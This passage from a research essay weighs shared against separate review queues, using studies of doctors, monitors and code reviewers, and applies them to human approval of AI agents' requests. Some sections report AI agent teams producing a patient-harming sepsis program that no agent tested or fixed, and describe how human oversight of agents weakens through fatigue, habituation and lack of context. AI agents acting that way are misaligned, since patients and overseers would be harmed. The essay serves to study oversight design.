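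Each server's bonus falls if she serves her own customers badly, but the servers still hurry because the next customer is valuable and a colleague might get there first. *Pooling Agents for Customer-Intensive Services* proposes that servers pay part of the bonus for every customer into a common pot, which they split equally. In the example with V at 10, a payment of about 5 per customer would bring the servers back to 20 minutes per customer, and customers would still wait only two and a half minutes. The usual remedy for loafing is the opposite, which is to tie people's rewards more closely to their own work.

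The argument is purely theoretical, and it applies only when servers gain from each extra customer. Doctors paid a flat rate per shift, like those in California, don't have that incentive to hurry. The Shanghai cashiers had it, and Wang and Zhou's competition effect is the same incentive, but a cashier who scans faster doesn't harm the customer.

### Doctors with fast colleagues

Colleagues can make a person hurry even without a bonus. Silver (2016), in *Essays on Labor Economics and Health Care*, studied 19.3 million visits to 137 emergency departments in New York State between 2005 and 2013. Each doctor was solely responsible for her own patients and for any malpractice claim over their care. But the doctors on duty shared the incoming patients, so a slow doctor left more of them to her colleagues. Most departments also had a central board showing who was treating whom.

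Doctors worked with different colleagues from shift to shift, and sometimes the group changed during a shift. Silver estimated how fast each doctor worked with each group in about half of their shifts together, then used that estimate to predict that doctor's speed in the other half. This prevents an unusually busy day from creating a false link between the group and the results. He also found that doctors changed pace as soon as their colleagues changed.

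A group that was two standard deviations faster for a particular doctor made her work 12.6% faster. Silver then looked at the 10% of patients at the highest risk of dying.

| Patients at highest risk | Usual level | Change when the doctor works with the faster group |
|---|---|---|
| Charges per patient | about $2,000 | −2.9% |
| Patients who get a CT scan | 22.35% | −0.94 percentage points |
| Patients who get a chest X-ray | 30% | −0.64 points |
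| Patients who get a heart tracing (EKG) | 39% | −0.88 points |
| Deaths within 30 days | 4.2% | +0.21 points |

The rise in deaths is about 5% of the usual rate. Across all patients, the faster pace made no difference to deaths, presumably because most people who come to an emergency department are not in danger.

The evidence on tests is much stronger than the evidence on deaths, for which the 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 0.42 points. The effect was proportionally larger for high-risk patients with vague complaints, such as chest or abdominal pain, where a doctor is most likely to miss something. That fits the explanation, but the dissertation gives the rise in deaths when a doctor works 10% faster as 9% in one place and 20% in another. Silver found no sign that doctors in fast groups got sicker patients. His records leave out patients admitted to the hospital, about 18% of the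 total, but admission rates did not change on days when doctors worked with faster groups. In the published version, *Haste or Waste?* (2021), he concludes that the cutbacks caused "large reductions in quality of care".

Silver describes peer pressure as raising the "shadow price" of a doctor's time, which is p in the reviewer example. These doctors answered for every case by name, so s was already close to 1, but they still cut back. So tracing decisions to a named person doesn't guarantee care if colleagues are pressing that person to keep up. However, Silver did not compare shared queues with separate ones, and doctors with their own waiting patients may also feel pressed for time.

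### A hurried doctor is not the same as a fast one

Doctors who were habitually slower did not get better results. Among high-risk patients, a doctor who was 10% slower than a colleague in the same hospital spent about 5.6% more money per patient and had a slightly higher death rate, by 0.03 percentage points. Comparing doctors with one another would suggest the extra time was wasted.

Comparing each doctor with herself gives a different answer. When a habitually fast doctor sped up by a further 10%, deaths among her high-risk patients rose by about 7%. When a habitually slow doctor did the same, deaths hardly changed. Silver's explanation is that more skilled doctors need less time to reach a safe decision, so when they hurry they leave out something that matters. Slower doctors order more tests than their patients need and can drop some of them safely.

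If reviewers are similar, ranking them by speed would be a poor way to find the careless ones, since the fastest might be the best. A drop in the time one reviewer usually takes on similar cases would be a better warning, though it could also mean that the reviewer was improving.

### When a faster colleague slows a doctor down

*Do Independent and Parallel Processing Physicians Influence Each Other's Performance?* (Saghafian, Imanirad and Traub) found the opposite effect on speed to the one Silver found. It analysed 110,325 visits to one emergency department, where a computer assigned patients to doctors by rotation. Doctors slowed down when they worked alongside a faster colleague and sped up alongside a slower one.

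The researchers' explanation is that doctors compete for tests. Fast doctors order fewer, which leaves the laboratory and scanners freer for their colleagues. Those colleagues then order more tests, and their patients stay longer waiting for the results. The effect was stronger on busy shifts, when tests were scarcer.

The assignment rule may explain part of the disagreement. Under rotation, a slow doctor doesn't leave extra patients to her colleagues, so they have less reason to press her to work faster. If this is right, the pressure in Silver's hospitals came from sharing the incoming work, and rotation would reduce it. Nobody has tested this directly, and one department may differ from 137 others in many ways.

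The results for quality are less encouraging. Saghafian and colleagues measured quality mainly by how many patients returned within 72 hours, and found that doctors did worse alongside a better colleague. Better doctors admitted more patients to the hospital, which left fewer beds for the others' patients. A doctor's results can therefore depend on her colleagues even when each doctor has her own patients and records show who treated whom.

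### The end of the shift

Doctors also hurry when they want to go home. Chan (2018), in *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, found that emergency doctors accepted fewer patients near the end of a shift and spent less time on those they accepted. These patients cost the hospital more, because doctors used its resources to save their own time. In the hour after they would normally have finished work, doctors were willing to use hospital resources worth more than six times their market wage to protect their leisure.

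Making doctors accept patients until the last minute of a shift would keep them busier but lead to more hurried care. Chan found this trade-off by comparing shifts with different amounts of overlap. He concluded that, on balance, doctors turned away roughly the right number of patients, given that a hospital cannot directly control how carefully they treat each one.

Hurrying raised the use of hospital resources in Chan's study and lowered it in Silver's, so the amount of testing is no more reliable than speed as a measure of how carefully doctors work. *Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department* reports less imaging later in a shift, but cannot separate the effect of a growing workload from doctors' reluctance to leave results for someone else to read. Other shortcuts are harder to see. According to *Efficiency in health care*, Freedman and colleagues found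 that clinicians under unexpected time pressure recorded fewer diagnoses, gave less preventive care and left more for later visits.

Food-safety inspectors are closer to reviewers, since their job is to find faults. Ibanez and Toffel analysed thousands of inspections for *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, and 5.1% fewer when an inspection was likely to make them finish late. They also cited more violations after visiting a place that had done badly, and a count of completed inspections would not show any of these differences.

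## Whether people check less carefully when others share the task

People may look less closely at a case because they are short of time or because they believe somebody else will deal with it. Psychologists call the second effect *diffusion of responsibility*, meaning that each person feels less responsible for a problem when others could also handle it.

People can share checking in two ways, each with a different danger. Several people may check the same item, as when a company requires two signatures on a payment, and each may look less closely because others are looking too. Or an item may wait in a pooled queue for one person to take it. The main danger then is that it sits there because everyone expects a colleague to take it. Whoever does take it has no second checker to rely on.

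### Two people watching the same machine

Engineers often duplicate critical parts because, if a part fails one time in ten, two independent parts both fail only one time in a hundred. But two people checking the same work are not independent if they know about each other.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested this with 36 people in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals, changed coolant and monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another. The system made 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes, and participants had to open two readings to check each one fully. Some participants worked alone. The experimenters told the others that a partner at the next desk was monitoring the same system and that only the team's result would count. Partners could not see each other's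 screens and were not allowed to talk.

| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112.3 |
| Each person with a partner | 84.6 |
| Pair, counting a check by either partner | 125.0 |

People with a partner checked about 25% less than people working alone. The pair together covered slightly more diagnoses than one person alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person. The averages suggest a smaller loss. Two people checking independently, each as often as the solo participants, would have covered about 137 diagnoses, so the pairs got about half the expected gain over one person. The experiment was too small to distinguish that from no gain.

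The gap widened during the 48-minute session, as people working alone gradually checked slightly more and those with partners slightly less. The effect might be larger over a full working day.

The automation never failed in this experiment, so participants had no failures to miss. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that included failures. Participants who had a partner and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair did no better than one person. A loss of that size can cancel the benefit of a second checker if people are good at the job. If someone working alone finds eight of every nine failures, a partner who finds 25% fewer finds six and misses three. If the partners' misses are independent, both miss the same failure one time in nine, as often as one person working alone would miss it. If someone working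 alone finds only half the failures, the pair still finds about 61% after the same 25% loss.

Another group in those experiments also had partners but expected individual feedback afterwards. They checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and together the pair caught more than one person did. So sharing an item does not always make people careless, and in these experiments expecting feedback was enough to prevent it.

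Studies of this kind of task have repeatedly found that people check less carefully when they share it. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) ran a similar experiment with 46 people. According to Cymek and colleagues, those with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss failures, and a 2007 study by Domeinski and colleagues also found that people with a partner checked less. Neither study could show whether pairs did better than one person, because people working alone already checked almost everything.

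Adding still more people may not help. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan (2004) in which each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Crews of two or three would still be more reliable than one person, but larger crews could be less reliable.

### When someone has already checked

*Lean back or lean in* describes a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

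The new experiment in *Lean back or lean in* replaced the first checker with a robot. Forty-two students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects, using the mouse to uncover a small part of the picture at a time. In one condition they worked alone on unmarked boards, and in the other the robot had already marked the defects it found. The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards but missed five on the last 80. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students working alone found 4.2.

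Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and took their time searching. Students working after the robot seem to have looked in the right places but with less attention, so a manager who measured how long they spent, or even where they looked, could have missed the loss of care.

Something other than diffusion of responsibility may explain this result. The robot had made no mistakes on 240 boards, so the students had good reason to trust it, and its marks may have drawn their eyes away from unmarked defects. An earlier experiment in the same article found no loss of performance when people filled gift bags alongside a robot or another person, although that task required little searching.

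Karau and Williams's review found more loafing when a colleague was performing well and when people's contributions duplicated each other. Someone with an unreliable partner may instead work harder to compensate, which would protect against errors. But showing the second checker a record of excellent first checks could make that person less careful.

### An e-mail to fifty people

A group e-mail is closer to a pooled queue, because one answer is often enough. For *Electronic Helping Behavior*, Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005) sent 400 graduate students a message from a supposed fellow student who could not find the library's website. The message appeared to go to one, two, fifteen or fifty people, and asked one of them to send the address. The students did not know they were in an experiment.

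About 36% replied when the message was addressed to one or two people, compared with 14% when it was addressed to fifteen or fifty. The reply rate was practically the same for one recipient as for two, and for fifteen as for fifty. This pattern does not fit some theories, which predict that responsibility simply divides by the number of people.

A sender may be no worse off even if each recipient is less likely to reply. The table uses those two reply rates and assumes that recipients decide independently.

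| People addressed | Chance that each replies | Chance of at least one reply | Average number of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 36% | 59% | 0.7 |
| 15 | 14% | 90% | 2.1 |
| 50 | 14% | Over 99% | 7 |

A large group is more likely to produce an answer, but several people waste time giving the same one. A work queue can avoid this duplication by showing when a colleague has claimed a request. Blair and colleagues did not measure how quickly people replied, so their experiment provides little evidence about delay.

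Blair and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies. Barron and Yechiam (2002) e-mailed people a simple question about a university, either individually or together with four others. Those e-mailed individually were more likely to reply and gave more helpful answers. Markey (2000) asked for help in 400 chat rooms and found that help took longer to arrive when more people were present. The number of people present made almost no difference when he addressed someone by name.

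In one study that found no effect, Lewis and colleagues (2004) asked people to fill in a questionnaire and got similar response rates whether the message seemed to go to one person or fifty. Most surveys need many answers, so recipients may have assumed that their reply would be useful even if others replied too. Diffusion of responsibility should be strongest when one person's answer makes the others unnecessary, as with most requests in a work queue.

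These were favours for strangers. A reviewer has a duty to answer and expects to see the same colleagues the next day, so the reply rates are a poor guide to how many requests a paid team would neglect.

### Test results sent to two clinicians

Clinicians do have such a duty. Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009), in *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, followed 1,196 electronic alerts about seriously abnormal scans and X-rays at an American veterans' hospital and its clinics. After two weeks, 18% of the alerts were still unopened, and after four weeks, 7.7% had led to no action.

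Compared with alerts sent to one clinician, alerts sent to two had about twice the odds of remaining unread (95% interval 1.2 to 3.4) and about twice the odds of getting no timely follow-up (1.1 to 3.5). This is striking because Singh and colleagues counted an alert as read if either recipient opened it, and as followed up if either acted.

In the e-mail experiment, by contrast, a second recipient made no difference to each person's chance of replying, so at least one reply should have been more likely with two recipients than with one. The hospital result may therefore be partly due to which cases went to two people. The system sent a second alert to the patient's regular doctor when someone else had ordered the test, such as a trainee, a specialist or a stand-in. The person who ordered it might not see the patient again, and the regular doctor might not know why it was ordered. The analysis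 of unread alerts adjusts for trainees, who were much less likely to open them, but this cannot remove the other differences between these cases and those with one recipient.

There is some direct evidence of confusion about responsibility. When the researchers telephoned clinicians about missing follow-up, seven volunteered that somebody else was responsible. Of the 92 neglected results, 26 eventually led to a new diagnosis, including 11 cancers. Reading an alert did not settle who would act on it either, since opened alerts were about as likely to lack follow-up as unopened ones.

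### Asking a team or a named reviewer at Meta

The best test of pooled review queues comes from software companies, where a programmer's changes usually need a colleague's approval. At Meta, programmers can ask either a particular person or a whole team for a review. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) suspected that changes sent only to a team were waiting because of the *bystander effect*, the tendency to hold back from helping when others are present.

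They ran a randomised experiment with 12,500 programmers. For half of them, whenever a change went only to a team, the system also assigned one person, picked at random from the top three reviewers its software recommended. Changes spent 11.6% less time waiting for or under review. Changes that already had a named reviewer did not become significantly slower, which suggests that the new assignments did not merely take attention away from them.

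This is strong evidence that naming a team member speeds up a shared queue, but weaker evidence about why. The software favoured people who had often looked at the same programmer's work, so it also saved the team from working out who was suitable. Naming an arbitrary team member might have achieved less.

Rigby and colleagues also checked whether reviewers rushed, and found no significant difference in how long they looked at each change. That is only partly reassuring, because the students working after the robot also seemed to search as thoroughly as the others and still missed more defects. Rigby's experiment did not measure how many errors the reviewers caught, so it shows that people were slower to finish reviews that belonged to nobody in particular, but not whether they were less careful once they started.

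### Fewer errors from group requests at Mozilla

Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues (2026), in *Group versus Individual Review Requests*, did measure errors, and their result points in the opposite direction. They examined 66,318 changes to the Firefox web browser, developed by Mozilla and outside volunteers. About a third initially went only to a group, where any member could take the review, and most of the others went only to named individuals. The study measured whether each change was later found to have caused a regression, meaning it broke something that used to work.

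Group requests had 30% lower odds of causing a regression, after adjustment for the size and type of change, the author's experience and other factors. About a quarter of all changes caused a regression, so this corresponds to roughly 21% for group requests and 28% for individual ones. Group requests were also approved about three and a half hours sooner after adjustment, but this difference was negligible compared with how much approval times varied between changes.

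The number of completed reviews does not explain the result, since it averaged 1.16 for both. Kucera and colleagues suggest that reviewers who choose a change from a group's list may be better suited to it than reviewers picked by the change's author. A 2003 e-mail study, also summarised by Blair and colleagues, may show a similar effect. People on mailing lists were less likely to open a survey than people contacted individually, but those who opened it were more likely to finish. Sharing a request may put off the least interested people and leave the task to somebody who wants to do it.

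The Mozilla study is observational, so the lower error rate may reflect which changes went to groups. Automatic rules sent some kinds of change to groups, and teams differed in their habits. Developers also said that more people often look at a change that needs a group's approval, even if only one of them completes the review. Regressions in recent changes may not have been found yet. The result suggests that sharing a queue doesn't cause a large loss of care, but it doesn't prove that sharing improves care.

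Meta's result on speed is more convincing because the assignment was random, but the two studies also compared different things. Meta added a person to a team request without removing the team. At Mozilla, individual requests depended on reviewers whom the developers had chosen, and developers told Kucera and colleagues that without group requests the same few experts would get most of the work. A shared request may therefore wait about as long for a volunteer as an individual request waits for a busy expert.

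At both companies, reviewers could still be identified after the queue was shared, so they could still be accountable for each case. In the control-room experiments, partners' care dropped most when only the team's result counted.

### Teams of AI agents

Two 2026 studies looked for similar behaviour in language models. Models do not skip checks to save themselves effort, as people might, but the studies may still help to show which arrangements leave checks undone.

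In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave three models a puzzle that required finding an identification number by linking three facts in a computer log. The instructions always included a wrong answer as a preliminary guess. Some versions of the instructions also mentioned other AI models that would check the result and, if there were two or more of these checkers, added that they had all agreed on the wrong answer. No other models actually took part.

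With software reports as background text, GPT-5.4 was right every time without checkers, 97% of the time with one, and 23% of the time with two who agreed on the wrong answer. Its accuracy was 37% with five, so adding checkers did not keep lowering it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell less, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's essentially did not fall with any number of checkers.

Despite the paper's title, its results look more like conformity than a bystander effect. In most cases, the models did worse because they were told that others had agreed on a wrong answer, not because somebody else would check their work. Mentioning one checker who had expressed no opinion changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text. The exception was GPT-5.4 on one set of conversations, where accuracy fell from 98% to 25%.

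Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied agents that actually worked together. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight others. Every agent in a team used the same Claude model.

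The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the gap was 59 percentage points, but with Sonnet 4.6 it was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its gap on the other.

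Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to check from the agents' records whether *any* agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. A team had nine chances at each step, yet Mythos Preview teams did these things less often than the single agent. Across all five models, the sepsis gap averaged 24 points, and differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of it. These differences explained much less on the news task.

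Each agent here had its own part of the program, and no agent's part covered the safety of the whole. This differs from a pooled queue and from several agents checking the same item. Agents that kept to their own part were also following instructions, which users often want.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

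## What pooling would do to the human review of AI agents' requests

Suppose a company lets AI agents place purchase orders but wants a person to approve any order of €50,000 or more. Besanson (2026) works through this case in *SARC*, which proposes a framework for building legal and company rules into the software that runs agents. When an agent tries to place a large order, the software holds it and sends it to a group of procurement managers, any of whom can approve, refuse or change it. If nobody decides within 600 seconds, the software refuses the order.

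The company could instead assign particular agents to each manager. Suppose there are five managers, an order arrives every minute on average, and a review takes four minutes, so each manager is busy up to 80% of the time. About 16% of orders would time out before anyone opened them if the managers kept separate lists, compared with fewer than 1% if they shared one. Even if sharing made every manager 10% slower, only 2.6% would time out. These figures assume that orders arrive at random, that review times are exponentially distributed, and that managers may finish any order they open before it times out.

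So the case for pooling is strong if the aim is to reduce delay. But a timeout only blocks an order, so it matters more whether managers who share a list read each request as closely as managers who have their own.

### Models that hold the reviewers fixed

To calculate the wait, Besanson uses the standard formula for a shared line,

mean wait = P/(cμ − λ),

where c is the number of reviewers, μ is how many requests each can handle in an hour, λ is how many arrive in an hour, and P is the chance that all the reviewers are busy. Leaving the timeout aside, the five managers' orders would wait 2 minutes 13 seconds on average, compared with 16 minutes in separate lists. Besanson argues that human oversight is effective only if this wait is shorter than the time in which someone can still undo the action.

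That is a useful test of speed, but μ is a fixed number in the formula. If managers started approving orders after two minutes instead of four, the calculated wait would fall to about two seconds, so a loss of care would look like an improvement. Besanson warns that too many requests make people less reliable, but the formula doesn't include this effect.

Other recent models have the same gap. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates teams of developers and agents to find the cheapest mix. Agents' requests for help join a queue, and developers spend a fixed time on each request, using the hours left after their other duties. A backlog makes the agents work more slowly, write more bugs and ask for help more often, but it never makes the developers hurry. The model also cannot represent developers who each look after particular agents.

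*Queue & AI* (2026) simplifies further and treats the whole review team as a single server. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a pooled team of experts who take over cases from an algorithm. Their best policy sends the experts fewer cases as the queue grows, so a long queue lowers accuracy because people review fewer cases. Wang and Rachev assume that the experts' judgement is perfect and constant, but in practice people might also review each case less carefully when the queue is long.

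A search found no study that directly compares shared with separate queues for reviewing AI agents' requests, so for now any answer must be inferred from other kinds of queue. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant errors in some requests, randomly assign reviewers to a shared or separate queue, and count the errors they catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) already recommends planting errors to check whether reviewers notice them, so a company that does this could run the comparison with little extra work.

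### How reviewers compare with doctors, cashiers and programmers

The inference depends on which of the studied queues a review team resembles. The table compares them on six features.

| Feature | In a review team | Closest evidence | Likely effect of sharing the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom over time per case | A reviewer can approve in seconds or investigate for an hour | Emergency doctors, more than cashiers | Could make reviews longer or shorter, so speed is a poor guide |
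| Decisions traced to a person | Easy, because software can log each approval | Control-room partners; code review at Mozilla | Little loss of care if the log names the reviewer and someone uses it |
| Sight of the backlog | Depends on the screen | Mixed results from online and laboratory experiments | Unclear |
| Who assigns requests | Reviewers choose, or software sends them out | Doctors whose patients a nurse assigned | Depends more on the rule than on sharing |
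| What reviewers earn or answer for | Varies, and may include targets for speed or volume | The model of servers who earn a bonus per customer | Hastier reviews if reviewers compete for cases |
| Whether delay shows | An agent waits without complaining | Unread hospital alerts; code review at Meta | More unopened requests, unless a timer or a named person prevents it |

Reviewers' freedom to decide how to spend their time weakens the argument for separate queues. Doctors in California could use that freedom to chase test results, which freed beds without shortening anyone's care. A reviewer has fewer harmless ways to clear her own backlog. She might ask an agent for a missing document sooner, but the easiest way to go faster is to read less. If having her own queue makes her feel responsible for the people waiting, she could therefore become less careful.

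Individual reviewers' decisions are easier to trace than the work of the control-room partners who expected only a team result, because a log can record who approved each request. As in the earlier illustration, this can keep reviewers careful in a shared queue, but only if somebody checks the log and colleagues do not press them to hurry.

Seeing the backlog might add to that pressure. Kagan found that hiding the queue made almost no difference to errors, but the people in those experiments had no colleagues, so the result may not apply to a team.

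Assigning requests from a shared queue is hard to get right. Usually the next request goes to whoever is free, so a reviewer who wants a rest can keep a finished request open, as the doctors in Chan's study did with patients. Letting reviewers choose their own requests might match requests to the right expertise, which is one explanation for the good results at Mozilla, but it also lets everyone leave the tedious ones for someone else. Strict rotation prevents both kinds of avoidance but loses much of the reduction in waiting time that comes from pooling.

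Pay and targets could do more damage than sharing a queue. If a company counts approvals per hour, reviewers who share a queue have the same reason to rush as the servers who earned a bonus per customer. Assigning each reviewer her own queue removes the competition for requests, but she might still skim them to meet a target.

Delays in reviewing agents' requests are easy to overlook. Patients can complain about a wait, and shoppers in a long line are hard to ignore, but an agent's request can sit unseen for days, as many of the alerts about abnormal scans did. A time limit like the one in the purchasing example prevents this, but managers could then neglect half the orders and still have no backlog. The company would therefore need to count the orders that were refused automatically because no one reviewed them in time.

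The evidence therefore suggests that sharing a queue would do more harm to requests nobody has opened than to those a named reviewer is handling. Confidence in this is only moderate, because the best evidence that sharing need not reduce care is the observational study at Mozilla, where reviewers were mostly checking people's work.

### When the reviewer does not know the agent's earlier work

A shared queue can also lead to worse decisions by people who are fully accountable and trying hard. Suppose an agent orders the same machine twice under slightly different names. A manager who approved the first order may recognise the second as a duplicate, but a colleague who has never dealt with that agent probably won't. Recording the colleague's name does not help, because he lacks context.

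Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 about how they supervised coding agents. Twelve worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They relied mostly on planning the task with it beforehand and checking the result. They found checking hard because they felt distant from code they had not written. One spent a long time trying to change a font size.

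These developers were supervising agents they had instructed themselves. A reviewer from a pool would not have taken part in the planning, so he would start with less context. But familiarity also carries a risk, because some developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. Someone who had not agreed to the plan might be more inclined to check the agent's actual work.

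An obvious way to restore context is to give the reviewer a summary. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this approach, each with 12 people. In the first, people ran several tasks at once with an agent that used a web browser, and found it tiring to work out what had happened when they returned to a task. Person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts at ordering a pizza, five of ten at collecting recipes, and ten of twelve at comparing ticket prices.

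The researchers then designed a display showing what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, but it still gives a reason to doubt that a good summary will make a reviewer who doesn't know the work as reliable as one who does.

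People in the first study also changed their minds about what counted as a correct result while the agent was working. A reviewer from a pool may not know what the user now wants, and the record of the agent's actions may not show it. The loss from pooling should therefore be small when a request contains everything needed to judge it, and large when the request comes in the middle of a long project.

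### Fatigue and habit

Fatigue is a separate problem, because a reviewer can tire of approving requests from any kind of queue. In a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of automated systems wears down the attention and skill needed to supervise them.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the human review of 125 possible actions by a coding agent, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review until reliability reaches 20%. When the software sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced that to 42%. Turan made up the fatigue curve, so the simulation shows what would happen if people tired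 this way, not how quickly they tire.

The same curve suggests that pooling could help with fatigue. Suppose two reviewers receive 50 requests in a shift. If they share a queue and split the requests equally, each reviews 25. If they have separate queues and one happens to get 35, her reliability falls to 80% by the last request, while her colleague has time to spare. A shared queue loses this advantage if one reviewer works faster than the other and ends up with most of the requests.

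Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied real reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate*. They examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects in the first seven months of 2025, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
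| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Comments on specific lines of code also fell, from 1.01 per review in people's first reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Yu and colleagues think reviewers got into the habit of approving while their workload grew. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same months, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

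But the agents may have improved, and a reviewer has less to comment on when the code has fewer faults. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the quality of the code. The longer times fit a growing backlog better than closer reading, but the records can't separate the two.

The study does not compare kinds of queue. If the habit is real, a dedicated reviewer might be at particular risk, since she sees the same agent's work day after day. But moving reviewers between agents, as a shared queue does, might not break the habit. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by about nine percentage points for each of the three with enough data.

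### Feeling responsible

A reviewer can be formally accountable without feeling responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether having few options is one reason for this, with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system let participants select one, two, four or all six, depending on their group. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever participants did, and the researchers then asked them how responsible they felt.

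Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who could select two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. All participants could also reject every action, but they did so in less than 2% of decisions, presumably because rejecting did nothing to save the drone.

Many help requests look like the single-action version of the experiment. An agent proposes one plan, and the reviewer can either approve it or stop the work. She may then feel little responsibility for the outcome, even if she has her own queue and her name is on the approval. Giving her a real alternative might increase her sense of responsibility more than changing the queue would, but the experiment cannot show which matters more because no participant shared the task with another person.

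Feeling responsible is also different from deciding well. The group offered only one action made the best decisions in the first nine emergencies, because that action was always correct and they could not choose another.

### Shared helpers for driverless cars

Some companies already run shared queues of requests from machines. When a driverless car or truck meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a request for advice to a person in a remote centre. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 of these helpers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, Not Control* (2026).

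Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they ran these centres, and they described arrangements close to a pooled queue. Waymo wrote that a helper usually spends only seconds on a request before returning to a "general pool". Software matches each request with a free helper who has the right certificate, and a senior team deals with collisions and other complex events. At Tesla, helpers watch a queue of requests but cannot choose among them, because software assigns each request.

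The companies also keep track of who did what. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, starts recording when a helper opens the software and links the session to that person's user identity. May Mobility regularly reviews each helper's performance, and its managers watch helpers at work. Tesla audits a random selection of requests to check whether the helper took the right action. Motional's measures include how long a helper takes to connect and resolve a request, which could encourage helpers to rush if managers gave it too much weight.

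These records make helpers accountable for a case only once somebody has picked it up. The companies deal with unanswered requests mainly through the design of the vehicle. If nobody responds, an Aurora truck is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars resolve most of their own requests before a helper answers. If these systems work as described, a neglected request causes a delay at worst.

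Remote assistance shows that companies can run a shared queue on a large scale and still trace each answer to a person, but it provides little evidence of how careful those answers are. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often helpers intervene, and none of the published replies gives a rate of wrong answers.

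The senator's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. The companies had all given assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The helper may have been careless, misread the scene after seeing it for a few seconds, or seen an outdated picture. A dedicated helper could have made the same mistake, and only error rates from both arrangements could show whether sharing made it more likely.

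## Ways to share a queue and keep a named person responsible

A company with a shared pool like Waymo's can make a named person responsible for each request as soon as it arrives, rather than when somebody opens it, and still keep waits short. A pooled queue is fast because no worker is idle while a request waits, and naming someone on arrival doesn't have to change that.

Suppose software puts each new request on one reviewer's list, and a reviewer who runs out of work takes over a request waiting on a colleague's list. In the example of two identical servers, each busy 80% of the time, the mean wait is then 1.78 units, the same as with a shared line.

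The total number of unfinished requests, regardless of whose list they are on, rises and falls in the same way in both arrangements. New requests arrive at the same rate. Whenever two or more requests are unfinished, both reviewers are working, because an idle reviewer would have taken one over. With exponential service times, the time already spent on a request doesn't affect how much longer it will take, so the rate at which requests finish depends only on how many reviewers are working. An average of 2.84 requests are therefore waiting in either case. By Little's law, that average equals the arrival rate (1.6 per unit of time) multiplied by the mean wait, so the mean wait must be the same too.

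*On Jockeying in Queues*, a 1966 article, reached the same result for two servers who work at different speeds. In its model, a customer "jockeys", or moves to the other line, as soon as the lines differ by more than one customer. Only the averages match those of a shared line that runs in order of arrival. Individual waits vary more, because some requests still start before older ones on the other list.

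### How much of the gain depends on takeover

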